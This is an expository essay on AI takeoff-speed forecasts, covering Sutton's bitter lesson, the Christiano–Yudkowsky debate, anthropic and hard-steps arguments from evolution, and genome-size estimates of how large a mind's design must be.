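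Moravec's other examples are closer to modern machine learning. When ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on detectors that programmers had designed for the parts of letters. At 100 MIPS, programs could learn unusual typefaces from samples, and the best programs of the late 1990s learned to read letters entirely that way. More computing power let programmers supply less of the knowledge themselves. Moravec expected a large computer at a factory to do the learning once, after which the manufacturer could copy the results into any number of smaller machines.

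He pictured human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic in the lowlands, chess in the foothills, and social interaction and hand-eye coordination on the peaks. Growing computer power is a flood that slowly covers it. This implies gradual progress, because the water rises steadily and reaches different skills at different times. But he described a less gradual rise after 1990. Once researchers could afford better machines, the power available to individual programs grew from 1 MIPS to 500 in eight years. Forecasters call such a reserve of existing resources, beyond what a new method needs, an overhang. With an overhang, progress can be abrupt even when it depends on computing power.

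Moravec expected home computers to reach 100 million MIPS, his estimate for a human brain, before 2030. That is 10^14 instructions a second, roughly what a gaming graphics card now performs if an instruction counts as one FLOP. He allowed for computers a thousand times as powerful for training, but even one of those would have needed about six years to perform the 2 × 10^25 FLOP used to train GPT-4. Whether or not his estimate of the computing power needed to run a mind is right, it leaves out most of the computation needed to produce one by today's methods.

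### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues from this history in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress eventually levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes theirs. Sutton says researchers keep making this mistake because the computing power available to them barely changes during a single project, although it gets much cheaper over longer periods.

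He gives four examples. In 1997 a program that relied on deep search beat the world chess champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with more help from learning through self-play. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge about words and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed methods that looked for edges and simple shapes. Search and learning seem to him to be the two general methods that keep benefiting from more computation.

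Sutton agrees with Hanson that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, but he draws the opposite practical conclusion, that programmers should build in only the methods a machine needs to find this complexity itself. On this view, a mind may need a huge stock of knowledge even if its design is small.

Sutton's examples support computation alone less strongly than his conclusion might suggest. Someone had to invent the statistical methods that succeeded in speech recognition, and the neural networks that succeeded in vision were built on the assumption that the same pattern can appear anywhere in an image. Sutton himself says that computation led to success once people had found a way to use it well. The time this takes is part of the difficulty of creating intelligence, and he doesn't estimate it. He also chose four fields that fit his claim and didn't count any that don't. A fuller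 history of AI could test the claim, but these cases alone don't show how many new ideas are still needed.

Sutton's lesson also doesn't show that takeoff will be gradual. Byrnes's brain-like method would be a general learning method of the kind Sutton recommends, and Byrnes expects it to run on one graphics card. Anyone who infers gradual growth from simple methods also has to assume that the methods need a lot of computation to reach human level, or that they will be useful long before then.

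### Weaker versions first

Paul Christiano defends the second of these beliefs. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes him as Hanson's successor in the debate, but his case doesn't depend on intelligence having many parts. His 2018 essay "Takeoff speeds" defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. For example, the takeoff is slow if output rises from 100 to 200 over four years and then to 400 in the next year, but fast if it rises only from 100 to 120 over the four years and then to 240 in the next year.

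In *Hyperbolic growth*, Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output has taken since the year 0, using estimates compiled by the economist Brad DeLong. The first took 1,000 years and the second 600. The shortest, which ended in 1975, took 15 years, and the next took 20. In a slow takeoff, the world economy would therefore double almost four times as fast as it ever has, and then even faster.

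The forecast is based on the idea that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would transform the world almost as much. People would use it as soon as it was worth using, so its effects would appear in the economy before its successor arrived.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano's (2021) discussion of the essay's claims, Yudkowsky accepted that precursors nearly always exist but denied that they have to matter. He noted that an hour before the first nuclear reactor could sustain its reaction, there was a reactor that almost could, and that the Wright brothers' prototypes weren't just Flyers that flew 80 percent slower. He argued that a system with 19 of 20 critical insights may have less than 95 percent of the ability, and that even 95 percent of the ability may produce less than a tenth of the effect. He added that chimpanzees have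 most of the human brain's machinery but haven't built spacecraft that get a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano had already answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers will be trying to make each version useful.

That answer depends on how much effort goes into the weaker versions. In a later published conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano described the disagreement as one between seeing AI as an innovation and seeing it as an industry. New inventions usually work too poorly at first to matter much. By the time they do matter, many people are working on them and progress has become more predictable, as happened with aircraft and computer chips. He regarded nuclear weapons as the outer limit of what was plausible for AI. Even the Manhattan Project took years and tens of billions of dollars, and the country running it accounted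 for about a third of the world's munitions spending.

AlphaZero was a harder case for Christiano. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo rating scale, and AlphaZero was rated about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years, but it took about five. After allowing for faster hardware and for ratings that were probably too generous, Christiano guessed that AlphaZero was about ten years ahead of the trend. He said the jump was possible because earlier programmers had put very little effort into Go. Yudkowsky worried that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry or a measure that produces one.

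Christiano's explanation makes his forecast more convincing for language models, which attract enormous investment, than for a method that few people are working on. Byrnes expects his new method to be of the second kind. It would have to overtake a large industry before it attracted much investment, which makes it less likely to go unnoticed while it is weak but useful. But it won't go through that stage if the early versions are useless, as Byrnes expects.

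### Gradual growth can be very fast

Under the economic test, a takeoff can also count as slow even if AI output grows from about 1% of human output to equal it in four years. A comment apparently written by Christiano, on *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, gives an example in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. If human output stays at 1 and AI output triples every year, from 1/81 to 1 over four years, the total rises from about 1.01 to 2. The next tripling takes the total from 2 to 4, the first doubling within a year. The four earlier years fall just short of a doubling, but a little growth in human output would make up the difference, so this would be a slow takeoff.

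If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling of total output would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people did. The total would go from 1.125 to 2.25 times human output in that year, after growing by only about an eighth before it. This would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, although AI output would have followed a smooth exponential the whole time. Steady technical progress can therefore count as a fast takeoff, because AI is too small a part of the economy to affect the total much until late in the process.

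The comment lists reasons to expect a slower takeoff than this model implies, chiefly that people and machines working together can produce more than the sum of what each produces alone. Even so, the writer puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 40 to 50 percent, up from 30 percent at the time of the original essay. Nearly all the increase is in cases close to the boundary between fast and slow, and the writer gives less than 10 percent to the kind of abrupt leap Yudkowsky has in mind. Another commenter thought people would add a negligible amount to what AI could do alone.

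Yudkowsky objects to using world output to measure takeoff speed. In his exchange with Christiano, he argued that regulation and slow adoption would keep AI from doubling the economy. If researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, designing one in an hour changes little, because approval takes most of the time. He expected growth to continue at around 5 percent a year until an AI became powerful enough to bypass the economy entirely. If he is right about the obstacles, Christiano's economic forecast could fail without a jump in AI ability.

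*Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's position, observes that even his gradual takeoff is much faster than any mainstream view predicts. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy helps explain why. It measures the distance from partial to full automation in "effective compute", which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms. Even a large distance can take little time to cross if spending grows while chips and algorithms improve, and AI may speed up all three. High training costs make it likely that weaker versions will come first, but they don't guarantee that each version will last long.

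The three views differ most on training cost and who has to supply a mind's knowledge. The cheap view and the computing-power view are both compatible with a small design, and Hanson can accept the computing-power view's claim that more hardware explains much of AI's progress. Whether unfinished designs are useful is a separate question that can't be answered from any of the five costs.

| Cost | Cheap view (Yudkowsky, Byrnes) | Knowledge view (Hanson) | Computing-power view (Moravec, Sutton, Christiano) |
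|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery cost | A few deep insights, or one method that may be hard to find | High in total, in many small pieces spread over many teams | Moderate, since general methods do well once computers are fast enough |
| Design size | Modest or small | Large if people must write in the knowledge, smaller if the system can learn it | Small, because the system learns most of what it needs |
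| Training cost | Low | High, because there is so much to know | High, and the main obstacle |
| Running cost | Low | Substantial, but no special obstacle | High at first, falling as hardware gets cheaper |
| Improvement cost | Low, at least once the system works | High, with many small gains | Uncertain, with steady gains while computation and algorithms keep improving |

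## What the evolution of intelligence says about its difficulty

Natural selection produced general intelligence without planning or aiming for it. Engineers can plan and aim for it, so it seems they should be able to produce it too. In 1976 Moravec compared them to people who wanted to fly, since birds, bats and insects proved that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises: evolution produced human intelligence by ordinary mechanical means, and if evolution can do that, people can probably build human-level AI before long.

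Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, spell the argument out more fully:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, human intelligence is "non-hard" for evolution to produce, meaning that evolution doesn't need extraordinary luck.
3. If human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably build it before too long.

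Hardly anyone in the debate disputes the first premise, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the last. The open questions are whether evolution was lucky and whether engineers can match what evolution does without luck. Both are about how hard a design for intelligence is to find. Even if every premise is true, a design that is easy to find could still be very expensive to train or improve.

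In another version of the argument, engineers rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom thought this would take more computation than even another century of progress in chips would provide, unless better search methods enormously reduced the amount needed.

### Observers always find that they evolved

Shulman and Bostrom describe two possible scenarios. In the "Non-hard" scenario, many simple designs for intelligence exist, small improvements lead smoothly from the first nervous systems to human brains, and human-level intelligence eventually evolves on most planets with life. In the "Hard" scenario, workable designs are rare, no smooth path leads to them, and human-level intelligence evolves on only one in 10^1000 planets with life.

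In both scenarios, the inhabitants of a planet where intelligence evolved would look back and find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds that produced observers can have anyone looking at them. The fact that humans evolved is therefore much weaker evidence than it seems that intelligence evolves easily.

Shulman's slides, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, compare intelligence with sonar, which also evolved on Earth. The existence of sonar is evidence that it isn't very hard to evolve, because people could easily have lived on a planet without it, and probably would have if it were. The existence of intelligence doesn't provide the same evidence, because people could only find themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved. An engineer would therefore be naive to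 conclude, just because both evolved here, that they are about equally hard to produce.

Some researchers don't accept that the selection effect removes the evidence. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* describes Whitmire's objection, which is about the origin of life.

According to that 2026 paper's summary, Whitmire argues for calculating the probability as it stood before life began, when Earth was one lifeless planet among many similar ones. At that point, life was much more likely to appear on Earth if life starts easily, so its appearance is evidence that it does. The same reasoning would rescue the evolutionary argument. But it overlooks that people ask about Earth because they live on it. They didn't choose it in advance and wait to see whether life would appear, so they were bound to find life there, just as a survey of lottery winners would find that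 every ticket had won.

### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

Philosophers have not settled how much you can infer from the fact that you exist, and the two leading answers lead to opposite conclusions about the evidence from evolution. Shulman and Bostrom introduce them with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each alone in a numbered room. You know these rules, and you see that your room number is 10 or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

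The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) tells you to reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, which is whatever group you count yourself as belonging to. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, while after tails only 1 percent of people are, so your room number favours heads by 100 to 1:

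P(heads) = 1 / (1 + 0.01) = 100/101, or about 99 percent

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses with more observers. Before you see your room number, tails is 100 times as likely as heads because it creates 100 times as many people. Seeing the number then shifts the odds towards heads by a factor of 100, which cancels the first effect and leaves each outcome at 50 percent.

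If the reference class for SSA is all evolved civilisations, learning that we evolved doesn't favour either scenario, because every civilisation in the class would learn the same thing whether intelligence is Hard or Non-hard. Under SIA, learning this favours Non-hard by a factor of 10^1000, because that scenario contains 10^1000 times as many civilisations like ours. Even if all the other evidence favoured Hard by a trillion trillion to one, the odds would still be 10^976 to 1 in favour of Non-hard.

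That number is a good reason to be wary of SIA, which yields a near-certain conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. SIA also implies that anyone who gives any credence to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain of it. A weakness of SSA is that its answers can change with the reference class. For example, if you count only people who have found that they are in the first ten rooms, the probability of heads stays at 50 percent under SSA.

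Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose a rule meant to avoid both problems. They split the evidence into the fact that someone with exactly your memories exists and the fact that you are that person out of everyone you might have been. A larger population makes the first fact more likely and the second less likely, and the two effects cancel. For example, if Alice is Welsh and knows nothing else about the populations of Wales and the United States, her birth suggests that the Welsh are a larger share of the two countries' combined population, but nothing directly about the size of that population. Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class doesn't affect the conclusions that matter, provided the class is large enough. The proposal is recent and leaves the formal theory of reference classes to later work, but it supports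 the view that our existence alone is no reason to expect many other civilisations.

People who accept the self-indication assumption (SIA) can largely assume that evolution didn't need extraordinary luck to produce intelligence. Everyone else needs evidence beyond what any observer would be bound to find.

### Clever animals on other branches

Any innovation that human intelligence required must appear among human ancestors, however unlikely it was, but it need not also appear in animals on other branches of the tree of life. When it does, biologists call this convergent evolution, and it is evidence that the innovation isn't very hard to evolve.

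Octopuses are the most distant example. Their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm-like creature with a primitive nervous system, which lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows and ravens, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, hide food and deceive possible thieves, and a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube. Elephants, whose line separated from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable in some ways to the great apes. If learning and tool use of this kind needed extraordinary luck to evolve, most civilisations would find no such animals outside their own ancestry.

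Whether crows and apes are one case of intelligence evolving or two depends on what their common ancestor already had. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) describes a long dispute about this. Mammals reason with the neocortex, six ordered layers of neurons on the outside of the brain. Birds have no such layers. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that a disorderly-looking region of the bird brain, the dorsal ventricular ridge, contains circuits much like those of the neocortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that they had evolved separately. If Karten was right, crows add little to the evidence from apes about how hard intelligence is to evolve.

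Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 mostly favour separate evolution. A team led by Fernando García-Moreno tracked developing brain cells in chickens, mice and geckos. The finished circuits looked very similar, but the animals built them at different times, in different orders and in different regions of the brain. Bastienne Zaremba and her colleagues found that birds and mammals also build these circuits from different types of neuron. Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025) concludes that the resemblance comes from convergent evolution rather than inheritance.

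Birds and mammals seem to have evolved their circuits independently, but partly from the same inherited DNA and cell types. The third study found that mice, chickens and humans share stretches of DNA that influence how these regions develop. Birds and mammals also inherited most of the same inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* describes many cell populations as deeply conserved across vertebrate forebrains, even where the brains are laid out very differently.

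This mildly supports Byrnes's belief in a compact learning method, because it suggests that a good arrangement can work with more than one kind of cell. The shared kit could also have led both groups to the same arrangement. Octopuses are better evidence that the arrangement can vary, since their brains look nothing like ours apart from being made of neurons. If several different designs work, a search is more likely to find one.

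Despite this convergence, the evolution of intelligence could still have depended on luck in several ways. The worm-like ancestor already had neurons, which may have been very hard to evolve. It may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains easy to extend. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all rely on light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. An octopus's way of thinking also might not lead to more general intelligence, just as a chess program's methods are of little use for anything except chess.

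No other living animal has reached human-level intelligence. This might mean that the last stretch is very hard, or that the first species to get there prevents the rest from following. Humans have taken over the role of dominant tool-user and caused many extinctions, so even if human-level intelligence evolves easily, a civilisation would usually find itself without equals. Shulman sets out three possibilities. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, it may require a hard step beyond the level of crows and octopuses, or their ancient common ancestor may by luck have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. We can't tell from animal behaviour alone which is right.

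### The hard-steps model

The timing of evolution provides separate evidence. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to appear on Earth is within a factor of a few of the time the planet will remain habitable. Evolution and the burning of the Sun are different processes, so he saw no reason why they should take similar amounts of time. If intelligence usually evolved in far less time than the Sun's lifetime, people should have appeared much earlier. He concluded that it usually takes far longer. If he is right, most planets become uninhabitable before intelligence appears, and on the few where it does appear, it usually appears late.

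Carter's explanation is that intelligence depends on a small number of hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time exceeds the period in which a planet is habitable. Suppose a step has a small constant chance, λ, of happening in each unit of time. The chance that it has happened by time t is about λt. If a second step can begin only after the first, the chance that both have happened is about λ₁λ₂t²/2, and for n steps it is:

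P(all n steps by time t) ≈ λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ / n!

The chance therefore grows as t to the power n. With one step, doubling the time doubles the chance of success, but with seven it multiplies the chance by 128. Among planets that finish within their habitable period T, the fraction that had already finished by time t is:

(t / T)ⁿ

Because the λs cancel, the date of success is evidence of how many hard steps there were, but not of how hard each was.

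If evolution on Earth has run for 4.4 billion years and has another 1.1 billion before the brightening Sun ends it, the fraction t/T is 0.8. With seven hard steps, only about a fifth of the planets that ever produce intelligence would have done so this early (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). That is slightly surprising but hardly rules out seven. With 20 steps the figure falls to about 1 percent, and with 100 it is roughly one in five billion. If the model is right, then, evolution on Earth can't have depended on hundreds of hard steps.

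The result depends on how long Earth will remain habitable. On average, planets that succeed have T/(n + 1) remaining, which in this example gives four hard steps. Carter originally assumed a habitable period of about 10 billion years and estimated one or two steps. He later used a shorter period and settled on five or six. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 1.0 to 1.9 billion years remaining. At the upper end, the figure for seven steps drops from 21 percent to about 8 percent.

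Hanson uses an analogy with locks to explain why we can learn so little about the difficulty of evolutionary steps from their dates. Someone has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, and you hear only about the people who succeed. Three of the locks take 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. In a typical success, each of these three takes about a quarter of an hour or slightly more, because anyone who spent longer on one of them ran out of time. The same would be true of a lock that takes a million years on average. Hard steps should therefore be spread fairly evenly through the history of a planet where intelligence evolved, however hard each one is.

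The even spread makes it unlikely that many hard steps happened recently. If there were seven and the last has only just happened, the model places the other six at random over the previous 4.4 billion years. The 6 million years since our last common ancestor with chimpanzees are only 0.14 percent of that time, so the chance that any of the six happened in that period is about 0.8 percent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore infer, with high confidence, that at most one hard step has happened since that ancestor. Shulman thinks it unlikely that more than one has happened even since the first primates.

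A single hard step could still be arbitrarily hard. Carter proposed the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain as hard steps. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes the genetic code and symbolic language as the two great obstacles. They argue that each involves a code and an interpreter, which are of little use without each other. A cell reads its genes with molecular machinery that the genes themselves encode, so the genes and the machinery have to become workable together. They conjecture that only a narrow range of evolutionary paths leads through such a stage. If they are right about language, that obstacle lies close to humans in evolution, and the intelligence of crows is little evidence of how hard it is to overcome.

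The model can also fail to account for a kind of bad luck that matters for AI. Suppose nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but most designs can't grow into human-level brains, and the first design to appear excludes the others. Most planets would never evolve human-level brains. The few that started with a good design would proceed on an ordinary timetable, so the dates of their evolutionary steps would not show how lucky they had been.

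### Were there any hard steps?

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, used the dates when life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence arose to estimate how long each transition would normally take. They started by assuming that nobody knows even roughly how long these transitions take, so they gave equal weight to every factor of ten between the time a bacterium needs to divide and 10^10 billion years. They then corrected for observers seeing only histories in which every transition happened in time.

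The fossil dates are evidence against very fast rates, because a transition that took a billion years probably doesn't happen every few million. But the dates fit very slow rates as well as they fit moderately slow ones, because observers can only exist where every transition happened within the habitable period, however unlikely that was. In the four-transition model, rates that gave intelligence better than a 1 percent chance of appearing in time had 18 percent of the prior probability and about 0.03 percent of the posterior probability.

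The weight given to the slowest rates depends on how slow a rate the starting assumptions allow, as Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge. With three transitions, rates that gave intelligence better than a 10 percent chance would get at least a tenth of the weight only if the assumptions ruled out expected times above about 40 billion years. They consider such a limit unreasonable, since a transition might need a precise combination of rare events. They may be right, but the fossils don't support an expected time of a trillion years over one of 50 billion. The model supports the claim that these transitions aren't quick much more firmly than the claim that they are astronomically rare.

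Mills and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They point out that Carter treated the Earth as a fixed setting, although its atmosphere contained almost no oxygen for roughly the first half of its history. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level, and the air has reliably held that much for only the last 400 million years or so, about 9 percent of the planet's age. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen. On this account, humans appeared late because the Earth became suitable late, and each transition may have been quite likely once conditions allowed it.

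The other evidence for hard steps is that each candidate seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give several reasons why an easy step might look unique. The first lineage to take it may have occupied the available space, or changed the environment so much that no others could follow. Other lineages may also have taken it and died out, leaving no recognisable trace after a billion years. For instance, biologists long thought that complex cells had acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts only once. They now know of an amoeba, *Paulinella*, whose ancestors did something similar around 100 million years ago. It has only three known photosynthetic species, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants, and if it had lived and died out a billion years earlier, nobody would know about it.

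This is a good reason to distrust arguments from uniqueness, but Mills and colleagues don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. A late start also doesn't show that a step was easy. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried a version of their model in which intelligence could evolve only after oxygen and then land vertebrates had appeared. This version put more weight on faster rates, but over 60 percent of the weight was still on rates that gave intelligence less than a one in 10^12 chance of evolving.

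The oxygen explanation also leaves part of Carter's coincidence unexplained. *The Abiogenesis Timescale* (2025) uses radioactive atoms to defend his assumption that unrelated processes rarely take similar lengths of time. Of about 3,000 kinds, only 38 have half-lives within a factor of ten of one year. If the build-up of oxygen set the pace of evolution, we still need to know why that took a large part of the Sun's useful life rather than a thousandth of it or a thousand times as long. Mills and colleagues accept that an unlikely rise in oxygen would amount to a hard step in geology. They suggest looking for oxygen on other Earth-like planets, where it should be common if their account is right.

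AI developers can ignore most of this dispute, because a program doesn't need photosynthesis or complex cells. Intelligent life could be extremely rare in the universe even if its brains are fairly easy to design. The part that matters for AI is the last step, to human intelligence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think language might have needed an improbable combination of genetic changes. Mills and colleagues reply, in effect, that other animals have most of the ingredients of human intelligence to some degree, and that several human-like species may have approached our level before we displaced them. The evidence from convergence makes it less likely that evolution needed great luck to get from the first nervous systems to crows, but it doesn't show which account of the last step is right.

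### From evolution to engineers

If evolution reached human intelligence without much luck, Shulman treats the difficulty of evolving it as an upper limit on the difficulty for people, who should do better because they can use theory and foresight. People built supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors, which evolution never produced, within a few generations of starting to try.

Evolution is also a wasteful way to produce intelligence. Natural selection favors animals that leave more descendants, and a larger brain that needs more food or a longer childhood may leave an animal with fewer. Much of selection acted on other traits, such as immune defenses against evolving parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and evolution can get stuck with a design that an engineer would abandon. Engineers also start with electricity and working computers, so they don't have to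 solve the chemistry that keeps a neuron alive.

These advantages still aren't enough to support a forecast. By one rough estimate that Shulman and Bostrom mention, between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have lived on Earth, and each was tested in a real environment that didn't have to be simulated. A search on that scale could reliably find designs that would take people many centuries to find. "Non-hard" is a broad label that covers anything evolution can usually do in the billions of years a planet allows.

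Vision is a good check on the inference. Eyes that form images evolved perhaps 40 times, so vision was easy to evolve, yet programmers found it extremely difficult for decades. They had mastered arithmetic almost as soon as they had computers, though no animal had evolved to do it quickly. Computers eventually learned to recognise images, so Shulman's upper limit held, but researchers in the 1970s could not have used it to tell how long that would take.

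Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that optimism about engineers therefore needs some other basis. They add that anyone optimistic enough wouldn't need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect people to solve even problems that were extremely difficult for evolution. The argument is most useful to someone who is moderately confident in researchers but seriously worried that intelligence might require an accident with odds of something like one in 10^1000. It gives that person a reason to worry less, but hardly helps them judge whether the research will take ten years or two hundred.

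The answer may also depend on the kind of AI. If symbolic language was the hard step, developers of language models have avoided much of it, because people had already created language and written billions of pages in it. Byrnes's brain-like AI would benefit less from that work, because it would have to learn from scratch. Its designers would have to find whatever enables human brains to create a language, which might be the one part of the design that evolved only by luck.

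## What the human brain and genome say about the size of the design

The instructions for growing a human brain have to fit inside a fertilised egg, so we can estimate the size of the design without knowing how much luck evolution needed to find it. People who think the design is small point to how little information the genome holds, to a cortex that looks like one circuit copied many times, and to how little separates us from chimpanzees.

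### How much the genome can hold

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair can take one of four forms, so it takes 2 bits to record:

3 × 10⁹ pairs × 2 bits = 6 × 10⁹ bits = 750 megabytes

The genome's 750 megabytes would roughly fill an old compact disc, as *Lost in translation* observes. The brain's share must be smaller, because the same genome specifies the rest of the body and much of it probably specifies nothing. In the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, Yudkowsky said that at least 90 percent of it was junk. That leaves at most 75 megabytes for brain and body together, and he thought the brain was simple compared with Windows Vista. The futurist Ray Kurzweil made an early version of the argument in Edge's *One Half an Argument*, using a figure of 23 million bytes, which he noted was smaller than Microsoft Word.

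Some readers of the transcript objected that DNA outside the genes has many uses, such as switching genes on and off. Another replied that even useful DNA adds almost nothing to the design if a random sequence of the same length would work just as well. The same reader said that comparison with the mouse genome shows that natural selection preserves at least 5 percent of ours, or about 38 megabytes. Length alone is a poor guide to complexity, since the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as long as ours.

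Listing the brain's connections would take far more information than any of these figures. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) assumes about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Identifying one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of 10¹⁴ connections needs 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and its genome has room to list every connection. The human genome can hold only rules for making connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire a grid of any size.

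Researchers draw different conclusions from this mismatch. *Comments and General Discussion on "The Anatomical Problem Posed by Brain Complexity"* argues from the mathematics of data compression that nothing can be more complex than the program and data that produce it, so most of the detail in a full wiring diagram would be redundant. *Lost in translation* concludes instead that much of the brain's functional organisation can't be the same in everyone. Both could be right, because some connections repeat a pattern, some arise by chance, and experience shapes others. An adult brain therefore contains a great deal that isn't in the genome, but only the inherited part counts towards the size of the design.

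Although 75 megabytes is tiny for a brain, it is large for a program. A commenter on *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, an essay that criticises Yudkowsky's remarks about the brain, described a project to write an operating system, office software and compilers in 20,000 lines, the length of a 400-page book. At 50 characters a line, that is about one megabyte, so the genome's 75 megabytes could hold 75 such systems. It could also hold the many small parts that Hanson expects a mind to need. If there were 5,000 parts, each could have 15,000 characters, or about five pages of text. The 75-megabyte limit rules out a design that spells out most of what an adult knows, but it doesn't settle whether intelligence has a simple core.

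### Finding the code and reading it

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a short code can specify a network that works from birth. The researchers used one network to recognise handwritten digits and a much smaller one to represent the genome. The small network takes the labels of any two neurons in the large one and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network for a few steps, fitted the small one to the resulting connections, used it to rebuild the large one, and repeated the cycle.

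A genome network with about 2,000 adjustable numbers could rebuild a digit-reading network with about 600,000. The rebuilt network got 94 percent of digits right before any further training, compared with 98 percent for a fully trained one and 10 percent for guessing. With 1,038-fold compression instead of 322-fold, it still got 79 percent. On small colour photographs, which are harder, a network compressed 92-fold scored 76 percent, compared with 89 percent after full training. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) also found that heavily compressed networks did as well as ordinary ones, though on two toy tasks.

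A large, working network can therefore have a small description. But the compression in these experiments was only a few hundredfold, far short of 600,000, and the researchers had to train the large network repeatedly to find the small one, so the smaller design was no easier to discover. The digit-reader's genome also did not help a network learn to recognise clothes, and slightly slowed its learning. It had captured how to read digits rather than how to learn. In the photograph experiment, parts of the compressed network did help with a related task, reading house numbers, so compression can sometimes preserve something more general.

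Zador's account of evolution suggests that real genomes may be hard to produce in the same way. He compares evolution to a slow outer training loop that has drawn on the lives of quadrillions of animals, and the genome to the compressed result. On this view, a programmer writing an equivalent 75 megabytes would have to rediscover the information that evolution accumulated over all those lives.

Another objection is that the genome isn't the whole design, since DNA can't grow into a brain on its own. Mitchell and Cheney's *The Genomic Code* (2024) compares the genome to the compressed middle layer of an autoencoder, a type of neural network that squeezes data such as pictures of horses into a few numbers and then expands those numbers into new pictures. The expanding half, or decoder, has to contain a lot of information about horses. In an animal, the cells of the embryo act as the decoder.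 DNA is almost inert, and it directly encodes only how strongly different molecules stick to it and to each other. The rest depends on chemistry that the genome doesn't have to describe. Embryos also build new decoders as they grow, because each new type of cell reads the genome differently.

Measuring only the genome and leaving out the cell that reads it would underestimate the total, like measuring a compressed file without the program that opens it. The size of the error depends on what the cell contributes. Much of its machinery does the same job in a liver as in a brain, and a programmer has no need to reproduce it. Programmers also start with a decoder, since their computers already come with chips, compilers and libraries that nobody counts as part of a new program. The omission matters more if growing tissue does work that is specific to the brain, such as guiding nerve fibres to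 the right places by physical forces, because software would need explicit instructions for that. Mitchell and Cheney list how much these self-organising processes contribute as an open question. Until someone answers it, the genome's 75 megabytes is a rough guide to design size rather than a strict limit.

### One circuit copied many times

A small genome can build a large brain if it specifies a part once and then copies it. Jacob Cannell's essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* traces this idea to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle, who found that the cortex has a simple and fairly uniform structure. Later writers added that all of it might use one learning method. Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* describes the human cortex as 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of neurons. The units start with random connections and learn in roughly the same way. If this is right,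 a region's size doesn't indicate how much design it needs. The first visual area has about 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason why its initial design should be more complex than a smaller region's.

Cannell thinks people learn nearly all abilities such as recognising faces, choosing a mate or watching for predators, and inherit only the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout, and a small library of simple circuits. He contrasts this with the view, popularised by the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, that the mind is a collection of inborn programs, each of which evolved to solve one such problem.

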